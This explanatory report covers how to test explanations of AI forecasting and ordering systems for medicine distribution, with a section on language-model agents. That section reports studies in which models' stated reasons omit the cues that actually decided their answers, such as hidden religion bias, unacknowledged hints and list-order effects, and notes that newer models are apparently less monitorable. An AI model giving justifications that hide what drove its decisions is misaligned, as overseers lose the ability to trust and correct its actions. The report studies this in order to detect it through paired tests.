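The same problem arises between different types of model trained on the same data. Balfaqih and Arief averaged each model's SHAP ranking over the 20 splits and compared the models in pairs. The average top-five overlap was 0.44, or about three shared inputs, and pairs ranged from 0.11 (one shared input) to complete agreement. Logistic regression and the two smaller neural networks put much of the weight on the product group and the destination, especially Nigeria and Zambia. The largest network and the tree models put it on quantity, unit price, weight and value. A logistics manager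 who asked why a shipment should go by air could therefore get an explanation based on the country from one model and on the cargo from another.

The best and worst of the six models differed in accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, and the tree models were reliably better than the rest. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from weaker models that missed patterns in the cargo data. A stricter test would compare only models that perform about equally well, such as the two tree models. Balfaqih and Arief advise logistics teams to act on inputs that rank highest in every candidate model, and to check an input that ranks highest in only one against other knowledge before acting on it. The advice is sensible, but models trained on the same records can all learn the same mistake. For example, past stockouts can make demand look low, which would mislead every model.

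### Faithfulness and planted causes

An explanation can be stable without being faithful to the model. A chart that always ranked weather first would be perfectly stable, even if the model ignored weather. To test faithfulness, an analyst can replace the top-ranked inputs with uninformative values and measure how much the predictions change. If the model relied on those inputs, its predictions should change much more than when the analyst replaces randomly chosen inputs.

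Balfaqih and Arief first replaced the inputs with their averages from the training data. But 43 of the 47 inputs were yes-or-no indicators, and their averages are values no real shipment can have, such as 0.13 for whether it was bound for Nigeria. They therefore repeated the test with values drawn at random from the training records. The table shows the average change in the predicted probability of air freight, in percentage points, for five replaced inputs.

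| Inputs replaced | Change with averages | Predictions reversed with averages | Change with random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five by SHAP | 18.3 | 22.5% | 19.3 |
| Top five by LIME | 16.3 | 17.8% | 17.9 |
| Five at random | 4.7 | 5.2% | 5.9 |

Both methods clearly found inputs that the models used. In the version with random values, the SHAP ranking had a larger effect than any of the 20 random rankings for every model and every split. But the random rankings were easy to beat. Fourteen of the 38 countries had fewer than 20 shipments each, so five randomly chosen inputs often included several that rarely applied. A simpler ranking, such as one that puts the most common destinations first, might also have beaten them. The test also used one overall ranking per model, so it doesn't show that the explanation of any single shipment was faithful. To test the explanation of a disputed order,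 the distributor would have to replace the inputs listed in that explanation and see whether the order changes.

Testing explanations on data with planted causes is more demanding, because the tester knows the right answer in advance. Hertel and colleagues generated 120,000 artificial examples of electricity demand, with built-in effects for the hour, weekday, month, holidays and a scaling factor, and added two noise inputs. They trained neural networks to forecast the series and compared several explanation methods with the known causes. The common sampling version of SHAP correctly assigned almost no importance to the noise, but it assigned the wrong importance to past demand, the hour and the weekday. A variant that sampled related inputs together, to keep the values more realistic, assigned some importance to the noise.

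Hertel and colleagues' own method came closest to the right answers. It uses a network trained to forecast with some inputs missing, so the software never has to invent values for them. The method found every planted effect at about the right size except the month's, which was about as small as the random noise in the data. The researchers calculated the right answers by applying SHAP to the process that generated the data, and they acknowledge that other assumptions could justify other answers. They also applied the sampling methods to a different network from the one their own method used. If that network had learned the effects differently, a faithful explanation of it would have failed the test.

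A tester can avoid this ambiguity by planting the cause in a model instead of in the data. The distributor's staff could write a small forecasting function that halves the forecast for antibiotics in August, and give it to the explanation software as if it were the vendor's model. If the software explains an August antibiotics order without pointing to the month and the product group, staff have no reason to trust it on a model they can't read. Balfaqih and Arief ran a basic check of this kind. For logistic regression, a formula gives the exact SHAP values on the scale where the model adds up its inputs, and their software matched them almost perfectly. The match rules out a programming error but is little evidence of how well the sampling works on a complicated model.

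### Correlated and unrealistic inputs

Supply data contain many inputs that rise and fall together, such as a hospital's recorded use, its past orders and its number of patients. A model can get much the same information from any of them, and the attribution will follow whichever it uses. Khan and colleagues showed this effect in a model that forecasts the output of a solar plant in Portugal. They removed four inputs that largely duplicated the forecast sunlight or could be worked out from other inputs. The error rose only from 11.79% to 11.85% of the plant's capacity, but the average SHAP share of the sun's height in the sky rose from 0.12 to 0.76 kilowatts, and an input that had ranked low became the second most important.

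Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when two inputs carry the same information, no method can produce a full ranking of inputs that is both stable and faithful to the model. One training run can produce a model that relies mainly on the first input, and another an equally good model that relies mainly on the second. A ranking that always puts the first input on top is unfaithful to the second model, and a ranking that changes with the model is unstable. A method can avoid both faults only by ranking the two inputs as tied, which means giving up a full ranking. They surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable attributions in 68% of them.

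They suggest averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The average shows which inputs carry information about demand in general. It is less useful for explaining a disputed order, because that order came from one model, which may have relied on only one of the tied inputs. To explain the order, it is better to group recorded use, past orders and patient numbers and calculate a single share for the group. Staff then learn that the hospital's own history lowered the order, and they can check all three records.

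Correlation also makes many test inputs unrealistic. When SHAP software fills in missing values without regard to the other inputs, it creates cases that never occur. Hertel and colleagues give the examples of a temperature of 30°C in winter and a Monday midnight followed by Friday noon. In the freight study, drawing values at random could send one shipment to two countries at once. The model was not trained on such cases, so its output for them may be arbitrary, yet the software still averages that output into the explanation. A deletion test has the same weakness if it creates impossible cases.

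One remedy is to draw the missing values only from records that resemble the case in its other inputs. This keeps the combinations realistic, but an input the model ignores can then receive credit because it predicts one the model uses. Hertel and colleagues describe a choice between explanations that are true to the model and explanations that are true to the data, and argue that their method achieves both. For someone looking for faults in software, being true to the model matters more. A vendor should at least state which approach its explanations use.

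### Opposite signs and the impossibility theorems

Balfaqih and Arief also compared SHAP and LIME on a single shipment of 7,301 units of rapid test kits that went to Nigeria by air. All six models predicted air freight with near certainty, and according to SHAP, the destination contributed most in each. But for most of the models, the quantity had a positive SHAP value, pointing towards air, and a negative LIME coefficient, pointing towards truck or ship.

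The two results are compatible because they measure different things. SHAP compares the prediction at this quantity with predictions at the quantities of reference shipments, while LIME estimates how a small increase in quantity would change the prediction. Suppose a model gives an average shipment a 75% chance of going by air, and the chance peaks at 5,000 units and then declines slowly. At 7,301 units the chance may still be well above 75%, so the SHAP value for quantity is positive. A slightly larger shipment would have a lower chance, so the LIME coefficient is negative. A planner deciding whether to add 500 units needs the LIME result, and would wrongly conclude from the SHAP value that the extra units make air freight more likely.

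Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that calculating SHAP more precisely can't remove this problem. Their theorems apply to any attribution method with two properties. The shares must add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference, which they call completeness, and the shares for the sum of two models must equal the sum of the shares for each, which they call linearity. SHAP has both. If the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, which neural networks easily satisfy, such a method can fail to do better than random guessing at working out how the model behaves. (Caraker and colleagues describe the result as a proof that the two properties can't coexist, which is a mistake, since SHAP has both.)

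The shares assigned to a model's inputs don't determine how its forecast would change if an input changed slightly. Suppose a model forecasts a hospital's weekly use from its number of beds alone. It forecasts 50 vials for 60 beds, and its average forecast over the reference records is 40. Completeness requires the shares to add up to the difference, so the share of the beds is +10, whether the model forecasts 51 vials for 61 beds or 49. A share of zero is no more informative, because the forecast can equal the average at 60 beds and still change sharply at 61. A flexible model with many inputs can likewise behave in almost any way near the case while the shares stay the same.

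"Random guessing" has an exact meaning in the theorems. A rule uses only the attribution to predict whether a small increase in an input would raise the forecast. Its score is the probability that it predicts a rise when the forecast would rise, plus the probability that it predicts no rise when the forecast wouldn't. A coin toss scores 1, and in the worst case no such rule scores higher.

The worst case does not apply to every model. If a model adds up weighted inputs, a positive share for an input above its average does mean that a further increase raises the forecast. Real forecasting models may also be smoother than the proof allows for, but the distributor can't tell how smooth an opaque model is from its SHAP values. Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model repeatedly to find out. To learn how the forecast responds to beds,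 staff can run the model for 60, 61, 65 and 70 beds with the other inputs unchanged. This takes four runs instead of thousands, and the answer doesn't depend on a reference. The distributor does need a contract that lets it run the vendor's model on altered inputs.

### What drives the model and what drives demand

Even a faithful explanation describes only the model. In the freight study, the random forest's SHAP values showed that destinations in Zambia, Zimbabwe and Mozambique pushed its predictions towards truck or ship, while Nigeria and Vietnam pushed them towards air. Being landlocked didn't explain the pattern. Balfaqih and Arief suggest that it follows the road corridors from southern African ports, but they make no causal claim. The models learned to predict which kind of transport past planners chose, whether or not it was the best. If those planners flew goods to Nigeria out of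 habit, the model would learn the habit, and the SHAP values would correctly show that Nigeria pushed its predictions towards air.

An input that is unrelated to demand can still improve a model's forecast. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the quantity being predicted but help the model correct another input. It reports that SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to them. Suppose a hospital pharmacy issues 50 vials in a week, including 10 on loan to another hospital. The number of vials on loan varies independently of the hospital's own use. A good model subtracts the loans to get the true use of 40. An explanation will then correctly report that the loans lowered the forecast, but a manager would be wrong to conclude that lending reduces patients' need for the medicine.

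*Explainable AI needs formalization* treats this as a defect of the methods, but it is useful for someone approving the model to know that it relies on the loan figures. If a software update counted every loan twice, the model would subtract 20 from 50 and forecast 30 vials, the same mistaken forecast as in the running example. The distributor needs an experiment or other evidence of cause and effect to learn whether demand itself would respond to a change.

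### Explanations assembled from several vendors

The methods so far assume that someone can run the whole system. But one company may supply the forecast, another the supplier-risk score and a third the software that combines them into an order. Each may be willing to explain its part but not to let anyone else run it. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the final company assembles these partial explanations into one. The paper uses "AI supply chain" to mean the companies, models and data behind an AI product, not software that manages goods.

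Combining the vendors' explanations means multiplying their effects along the chain. If the forecasting vendor finds that one more patient adds 0.5 vials to the forecast, and the ordering vendor finds that each extra vial in the forecast adds 2 vials to the order, then one more patient adds 1 vial to the order. But each vendor estimates its effect from a limited number of runs. If both estimates are 20% too high, the combined effect is 0.6 × 2.4 = 1.44 vials, which is 44% too high. Hopkins and colleagues proved that, in a simple chain of models with random errors in each explanation, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

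The researchers tested this on networks of small artificial models with 12 original inputs. Each model passed its output to the next, and the researchers varied the length of the chain and the number of models that fed into each one. In each of 50 trials, they explained 100 cases both by running LIME on the whole system and by multiplying together the LIME explanations of the separate models. The two explanations agreed less about which inputs mattered and in which direction as the chain grew longer and more models fed into each step. Reversing a decision by following the combined explanation also consistently required a larger change to the inputs than following the whole-system explanation. In the researchers' hiring example, a rejected applicant who relied on the combined explanation would have to improve more than necessary.

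The models were artificial, and each LIME explanation used only 50 or 100 altered copies, so the explanations of the whole system were uncertain. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how large the error would be in a real ordering system. Rounding can make the error worse. If the final step rounds orders to packs of 20 vials, one more vial in the forecast usually doesn't change the order, and LIME using small changes gives the ordering step an effect of zero. Each input's effect on the forecast is then multiplied by zero, so the input appears to have no effect on the order, even if a slightly larger change would add or remove a whole pack.

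Hopkins and colleagues note that the final company could instead query the other vendors' models directly, at a much higher cost. The distributor can limit this cost by explaining only disputed or unusual orders. It needs a test version of the whole system where it can enter altered records and read the resulting order, but it doesn't need to see inside any vendor's model. If no vendor will provide a test version, the distributor should treat an assembled explanation as a list of things to check.

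### Finding hazards with explanations

An explanation can reveal a hazard. Suppose a counterfactual shows that a hospital's order would drop by a quarter if its recorded loans doubled. Staff can rerun the system with doubled loans, and if the order drops, they have confirmed the hazard. The explanation method doesn't have to be reliable, because the rerun tests the system directly. An attribution may be too unstable to cite to a regulator but still worth testing this way.

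Reassuring explanations cannot rule out other hazards, however many there are, because each covers a single order under that day's conditions. A model that handles 500 ordinary orders sensibly may still halve an order when a product's code changes or a national shortage begins. Overall rankings are even less likely to reveal a rare fault. In the freight study, countries with very few shipments had average effects close to zero, so a dangerous rule for one of them would rank near the bottom.

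Attributions also cover only the inputs that a model receives. If nobody has entered a ward's planned expansion in the data, the omission can cause a serious under-order, but a chart of the model's reasons will not show it. An explanation of the forecast alone will also miss a spending cap that cuts the order afterwards. When staff confirm a hazard, they can add a control for it, such as an alert when recorded loans double. A set of explanations that shows no sign of trouble does not justify removing a minimum order or a pharmacist's review.

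## Testing the reasons a language-model agent gives

A language-model agent writes its own explanation of an order. Suppose the distributor's agent reads suppliers' offers, chooses a supplier for each medicine, and adds a note such as "Supplier B offers the best balance of price and reliability." The note is easier to read than a SHAP chart, but the model may have chosen B for another reason, such as B's place at the top of the list. The note therefore needs its own test of faithfulness.

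### What an ordering agent leaves behind

The record of an agent's run starts with the prompt, the text the model receives, which contains standing instructions, the task and any data that other software adds. The record then includes the tool calls, in which the model requests information such as a stock figure or a supplier's email and receives the result. Many models also write reasoning text, or a chain of thought, before they act. The record ends with the order and a short justification.

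*Flowr* (2026) describes such an agent for large supermarket chains. The agent weighs suppliers' lead times, minimum orders, prices and delivery records, then drafts purchase orders, each of which a person reviews. The prompt and tool results would show the reviewer what information the model had, but not which part of it decided the order. The reasoning text and justification can omit an input that changed the order, even though they seem to explain it. The model produces them as it produces any other text, one likely word after another.

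In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 judge pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, it rejected the first application, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the second on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither answer gave religion as a reason, and a loan officer who read only one of them would have found nothing wrong with it. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion.

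### A paired test

The distributor can test its agent in the same way. It takes 100 past choices between two suppliers and runs the agent twice on each, once with supplier A first in the list and once with supplier B first, keeping everything else the same. For each pair of runs, staff record whether the decision changes and whether the stated reason mentions the order of the list.

Suppose the decision changes in 40 of 100 pairs, and the stated reason mentions the order of the list in 10 of those 40. The disclosure rate is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 pairs don't count because the order made no difference for the agent to disclose. The 40 changes would be a problem even if the agent disclosed every one, because a detail that should not matter may have decided up to 40% of the purchases.

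Some of the 40 changes may be random, because an agent can choose differently on two identical runs. Arcuschin and colleagues account for this with McNemar's test, which compares the number of changes in each direction. Random changes should split about evenly. If 34 of the 40 favoured whichever supplier came first and 6 favoured the second, chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in 100,000 tries. If the 6 changes in the unexpected direction were random, about 6 in the other direction probably were too, which leaves about 28 caused by the order of the list. If all ten disclosures belong to those 28, the disclosure rate is 36%. Running some cases twice without changing anything gives a better estimate of the randomness. The sample is also small. With 10 disclosures in 40 changes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%.

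Staff need a rule for what counts as disclosing a factor. Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as disclosed if the reasoning uses it as a justification or explicitly dismisses it, but not if the reasoning only repeats it. For example, "the offers are equal, so I chose the first" would disclose the order of the offers as a factor, but "Supplier B appears first" would not.

The analysis must keep the two runs of each pair together. An agent that always picks the first supplier would choose A in 100 of the 200 runs and B in the other 100, and *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) points out that such an average looks like indifference. The paper also measures how much a seller's wording is worth to AI shoppers by raising the product's price until the model chooses it only half the time. Six kinds of wording each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price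 increases that cancelled their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A distributor could use this method to measure how much extra its agent would pay a supplier that calls its product a best-seller.

The effect of list order varies between models. In trials with two neutral descriptions of software tools, *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models and DeepSeek chose the first tool 80% to 97% of the time, while Claude chose it 21% of the time. Order mattered most when the descriptions gave the model no other basis for choosing, so the distributor should test both close and clear choices and report the results separately. When an offer arrives can also matter. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time.

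*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that shopping agents told to ignore position still showed position effects, so this instruction is not a reliable remedy. The distributor could instead run each important choice in both orders and send the choice to a human buyer if the answers differ.

Besides list order, staff can test inputs such as a supplier's name, the format of its quotation or a remark about its founder. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model propose attributes to vary, which helps when staff don't know which ones to test. But if 50 attributes have no effect on the agent's choice, testing them all at the usual 5% significance level would produce two or three false alarms on average. Dividing the 5% by the number of attributes tested keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5%.

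### How often stated reasons name the cause

Turpin and colleagues helped establish this line of research in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing details to questions, such as an answer that a supposed expert favoured. These details shifted the models' answers but did not appear in the models' reasoning text.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. By Young's account, the researchers inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned a hint that had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a longer explanation is more faithful. When the researchers trained a model in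 a way that led it to exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The test posed each of 498 questions with and without hints towards a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate varied from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to their size.

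These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement and that the model itself may have changed. Judging the same answers by a second method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A distributor comparing two vendors' agents therefore has to test both with the same cases and the same judge.

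Models acknowledged a hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from stolen answers, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a false reminder of their own earlier answer. An ordering agent often sees the company's past orders, so "we bought from supplier B last time" would be a good detail to test.

An agent's final justification is less likely than its reasoning text to disclose what influenced its decision. A simple keyword count found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, found that the hint was acknowledged only in the reasoning text in 55.4% of the cases it examined, with rates for individual models ranging from 19.6% to 94.7%. If the vendor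 supplies the reasoning text, the distributor should store it with the order and apply the paired test to it separately.

Ordering agents also get much of their information through tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani et al., 2026) describes an experiment that gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's opinions, in identical words, either in the user's message or in a tool result. For answers that followed those opinions, the researchers measured how often the reasoning text recorded a decision to tailor the answer. Every model recorded the decision less often when the evidence came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The rate also fell when a model had to infer the opinions from raw emails or notes instead of reading a summary.

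Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. The study used opinions on matters such as politics and ethics, so the gap may be larger or smaller for supplier offers. But it had the same direction in all 15 models, which is reason enough to plant the test detail in a supplier's email, where the agent would find it in practice, as well as in its instructions.

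Newer models may be harder to check this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki expects the reasoning text of more capable models to become less useful for monitoring.

### Correct diagnoses and bad orders

An agent can also describe the situation correctly and still place a bad order. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested four models as managers of a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks. Each week, the model received noisy signs of hidden problems, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, and had to place an order and write down its assessment of the situation.

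All four models named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week, but their results differed widely. They scored between −0.23 and 0.62 on a scale where 0 is the score of a simple rule that ignores the signs of a problem and 1 is the score of a policy that calculates probabilities from the same observations. The two models that did worse than the simple rule named problems slightly faster than the two that beat it.

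In the runs where a long port blockage overlapped with rising demand, 34% to 43% of the weeks that a model had diagnosed correctly still ended in a stockout. Deb and Krishnan acknowledge that this is partly because a problem severe enough to notice is also hard to get through without running out of stock. The models that performed worse than the simple rule had stockouts least often in correctly diagnosed weeks, but they overspent on protection. A reviewer who approved orders because the diagnosis was right would have missed both kinds of mistake.

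Software can check part of an agent's justification without access to the model. In the running example, suppose the justification says that average use is 40 vials a week, the stock must last four weeks and the safety stock is 47 vials. The stock on hand, on its way and ordered should then total 207 vials. If the agent's order brings the total to 167, the order contradicts the justification, and the software can hold it for review. An order that passes agrees with the stated figures, but those figures may be wrong.

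### Language models that put attributions into words

Companies also use language models to explain other models' forecasts. The language model turns a table of SHAP or LIME values into a paragraph for staff. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) generated 660 explanations of forecasts for one French household's weekly electricity use. They varied the forecasting model, the attribution method, the language model and the prompting method. For comparison, they generated some explanations without giving the language model any attributions.

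Two language models then scored each text from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance to lay readers, relevance to experts and helpfulness. Texts based on SHAP or LIME averaged 4.28, and texts without attributions 4.24. Attributions improved only the score for relevance to experts, and only slightly. Scores varied far more with the model that wrote the text. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B 3.90. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two judges, so it scored its own texts, although the researchers averaged its scores with the other judge's to limit the bias.

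"Accuracy" here means the text gives the supplied values with the right signs and roughly the right sizes. If SHAP wrongly attributes a low forecast to a hospital's order history, a text that repeats the mistake can still score 5. Texts written without attributions scored 4.49 for accuracy, almost as high as the 4.53 for texts based on SHAP. The scores therefore don't measure faithfulness to the forecasting model. They don't measure usefulness to people either, because no human readers took part. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether readers would make better decisions with the higher-scoring texts.

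Explanations of SARIMAX, a classical forecasting method with readable coefficients, scored lowest, at 4.10, against 4.39 for gradient boosting when neither had attributions. The lower score is not a good reason to prefer gradient boosting. The researchers suggest that language models may be worse at writing about such coefficients, and a trained planner can read them directly.

Prose can also add a claim that the numbers don't support. For example, "Recorded loans lowered the forecast by 10 vials" can become "the hospital needs less because it lends more". To guard against this, the distributor should print the original values beside the text and have software check every number and sign against them.

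### Explaining a plan by rerunning the optimiser

Where an optimiser makes the decision, a language model can help explain it without inventing reasons. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (2023) introduced OptiGuide, which Microsoft used to plan where to put servers in its Azure cloud business. A planner asks a question in ordinary language, and the language model turns it into a change to the optimiser's input. The optimiser runs again, and the planner compares the new plan with the old one. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) gives typical questions, such as whether the company could still meet all demand if it shut down a factory. The method suits such questions because planning software already represents its goal and limits mathematically.

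The two clinics that shared 100 vials show how this works. Once the forecast for both clinics covered 0 to 120 vials, each received 50. Suppose the pharmacist at clinic A asks why she didn't get 60. The language model adds the condition that clinic A must receive at least 60, and the optimiser runs again. For a clinic that receives a vials, the expected unmet demand is

(120 − a)² / 240

At 50 vials each, the expected shortage is 20.4 vials per clinic, or 40.8 in total. With 60 for clinic A and 40 for clinic B, it is 15.0 and 26.7, or 41.7 in total. The pharmacist learns that her extra ten vials would reduce her clinic's expected shortage by 5.4 vials and increase clinic B's by 6.3, so the original plan was better by less than one vial. If she knows that clinic A is about to get more patients, a planner could reasonably overrule the optimiser.

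Anyone with the optimiser can repeat this calculation, so they don't have to trust the language model's account of itself. But the language model can still mistranslate the question. If it writes "at most 60" instead of "at least 60", the optimiser returns the original plan, and the pharmacist is told that her request would add no cost. *Large Language Models in Operations Research* (2025), a survey, reports that OptiGuide is over 90% accurate in practice at Azure, which could still leave nearly one answer in ten wrong. The software should show the condition it added in plain words, so that the person who asked can check it.

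Rerunning the optimiser shows how it used the forecast, but not where the forecast came from. If a forecast of 30 vials a week is too low, the order will be too small even though the rerun correctly shows how the optimiser calculated it. Staff can enter 40 instead and see how the order changes, but they need other evidence to decide which figure is right.

An agent that chooses order quantities by writing text has no optimiser that staff can rerun. The distributor could avoid this problem, for example, by using the language model only to extract prices and delivery dates from suppliers' emails, and calculating the order with a fixed formula or an optimiser. Staff would have to check the extracted figures, but they could reproduce the calculation.

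### Looking inside the model

Researchers are also trying to read a model's reasons from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For example, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes using a probe when the written reasoning omits evidence that may have changed the forecast. The probe is a small program that estimates from the activations whether a forecast is right.

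*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three such tools help people or software predict a model's behaviour. One answers questions about the model's activations, another describes them in sentences, and sparse autoencoders break them down into labelled features. An AI agent received a record of the model's behaviour and a proposed edit to the prompt, and predicted whether the edit would change that behaviour. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions over reading the record alone. This result held for both models in the main test and for three families of predicting agent.

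The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a hidden behaviour into a model. With naturally occurring behaviour, the tools usually detected both the relevant input and the behaviour, but their output almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The tool that writes sentences produced an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The experiment excluded methods that alter the activations and observe the effect, so it doesn't show that internal methods in general are useless.

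A buyer with only remote access can't use most of these tools, because it can only exchange text with the model and the activations stay with the vendor. The distributor could use them by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but the results so far are a weak reason to choose such a model. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own answers. This improved the predictions, but training the models to give open-ended explanations of their behaviour had mixed results. A remote buyer usually can't retrain the vendor's model this way.

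Editing the input and running the model again requires only remote access. To collect their test cases, Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent investigate each surprising behaviour with 5 to 15 such experiments, for about $1 to $2 per investigation. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. If the vendor still offers the model version that placed a disputed order, the distributor can investigate the order in the same way, by changing one line of a supplier's email and repeating the run 30 times.

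## Tracing how an unexplained error spreads

While staff rerun a disputed order to find its cause, the model keeps placing new orders. An error can spread in five steps: the model orders the wrong quantity, staff notice late, they blame the wrong cause, their correction leaves the fault in place, and suppliers receive orders that no longer match what patients use.

### From a wrong order to a shortage

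Suppose hospitals buy 1,000 packs of a medicine from the distributor every week, but the distributor's model orders only 900 from the manufacturer. The lead time is three weeks, so the first short delivery arrives three weeks after the first short order. If staff find the error after two weeks of short deliveries, three more short deliveries are already on their way, and the distributor is 500 packs behind. If they find it after eight weeks, the distributor is 1,100 packs behind. In general,

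deficit = weekly shortfall × (weeks of short deliveries + lead time in weeks)

Whether patients go without depends on the safety stock. If it holds 600 packs and demand is steady, no hospital runs short in the two-week case. In the eight-week case, it makes up for the first six short deliveries, and the other five leave hospitals 500 packs short.

Safety stock also delays detection. If staff react only to an empty shelf, they won't notice a problem until the seventh short delivery. By then the model has placed ten short orders, and hospitals will be 400 packs short unless the manufacturer can send some faster. Staff who compared orders with sales could have seen the gap before the first short delivery arrived. Sales vary from week to week, so one order 10% below sales proves little, but a running total of orders minus sales would keep falling.

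The deficit keeps growing because this model orders the forecast amount every week, however much stock is left. The order rule in the running example is safer because it tops stock up to a target. With a forecast 10% too low, a target that covers four weeks would be 400 packs too low, so the first wrong order would be for 600 packs instead of 1,000. The deficit would stop growing at 400 packs, but later orders would return to 1,000 and look normal.

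Opacity does most of its harm when staff look for the cause of an error. They may notice an order for 900 packs and leave it alone because they can't tell whether the model has allowed for something they don't know about. Once stock is low, a late supplier, a rise in patient numbers, a counting error and a low forecast can look alike. If staff blame late deliveries, place one extra order for 1,100 packs and leave the model unchanged, stock recovers, then starts to fall by 100 packs a week again. The extra order may also be too large, because hospitals may have bought the 500 missing packs elsewhere and no longer need them.

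The manufacturer has received eleven weekly orders for 900 packs, followed by one for 2,000. If it forecasts demand by averaging its last five orders, its forecast jumps from 900 to 1,120, even though hospitals needed 1,000 packs a week the whole time.

### How a shortage lowers the next forecast

A shortage can also damage the data the model learns from, because many sellers, like the clinics in Sierra Leone, record only what they hand out.

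Suppose weekly demand for a short-lived medicine is equally likely to be 800, 1,000 or 1,200 packs, so the true average is 1,000. Each week the distributor stocks exactly what the model forecasts, and unsold packs expire. The model then retrains on recorded sales and uses their average as its next forecast.

| | Packs stocked each week | Sales recorded at low, middle and high demand | Next forecast |
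|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 800, 1,000, 1,000 | 933 |
| After one retraining | 933 | 800, 933, 933 | 889 |
| After two retrainings | 889 | 800, 889, 889 | 859 |

The forecast keeps falling towards 800. At that level the medicine sells out every week, and hospitals are short by an average of 200 packs a week. The usual accuracy test would not detect this shortage, because forecast and recorded sales would both be 800, giving a measured error of zero.

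When the medicine sells out, the analyst should treat that week's sales as the minimum demand could have been, and use a statistical method that accepts such records. Deleting the sold-out weeks would make the forecast worse, because those are the weeks of higher demand. In the first row of the table, only the weeks with sales of 800 would be left. Recording the requests that the distributor couldn't fill would be better still, although hospitals may stop asking for a medicine they know is out of stock.

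The loop runs only when stock falls below demand. If the distributor always stocked 1,200 packs, it would record every sale and the forecast would stay at 1,000. Safety stock therefore protects the data as well as the patients. Cutting it to save money can start the loop months before anyone sees a worse forecast.

### Why orders swing more at each stage

In the bullwhip effect, swings in orders grow as the orders pass from retailer to wholesaler to factory. Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the name after noticing that retailers' orders for nappies swung widely even though parents bought them at a fairly constant rate. In *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) calculated how much of this growth comes from forecasting and lead times alone. Their related book chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*, gives the derivation.

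Suppose customer demand varies independently from week to week around a constant average. A retailer forecasts weekly demand by averaging the last p weeks, and each week it tops up its stock to a target of L times that average, where L is the lead time in weeks. Its order has to replace what it has just sold and also cover any change in the target. When a new week enters the average, the oldest week drops out, so the target changes by L/p times the difference between the two. If Dₜ is demand in week t, the order is

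qₜ = (1 + L/p) Dₜ₋₁ − (L/p) Dₜ₋ₚ₋₁

The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient. This gives

Var(q) / Var(D) = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

If the retailer also adjusts its safety stock to its recent forecast errors, the ratio is at least this large. With a two-week lead time and a five-week average, the ratio is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32, or 2.12.

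For example, if customers buy 100 extra packs in one week, the retailer orders 140 extra, 100 to replace the packs sold and 40 to meet the higher target. Five weeks later, that week drops out of the average and the retailer orders 40 fewer than usual. A wholesaler who sees only the retailer's orders and follows the same rule orders 196 extra packs, and the next stage orders 274. Over three stages, the variance grows by a factor of at least 2.12³, or about 9.5, so a typical swing in orders is at least three times as large as a typical swing in sales. The factor is a minimum because the orders that later stages receive are no longer independent from week to week.

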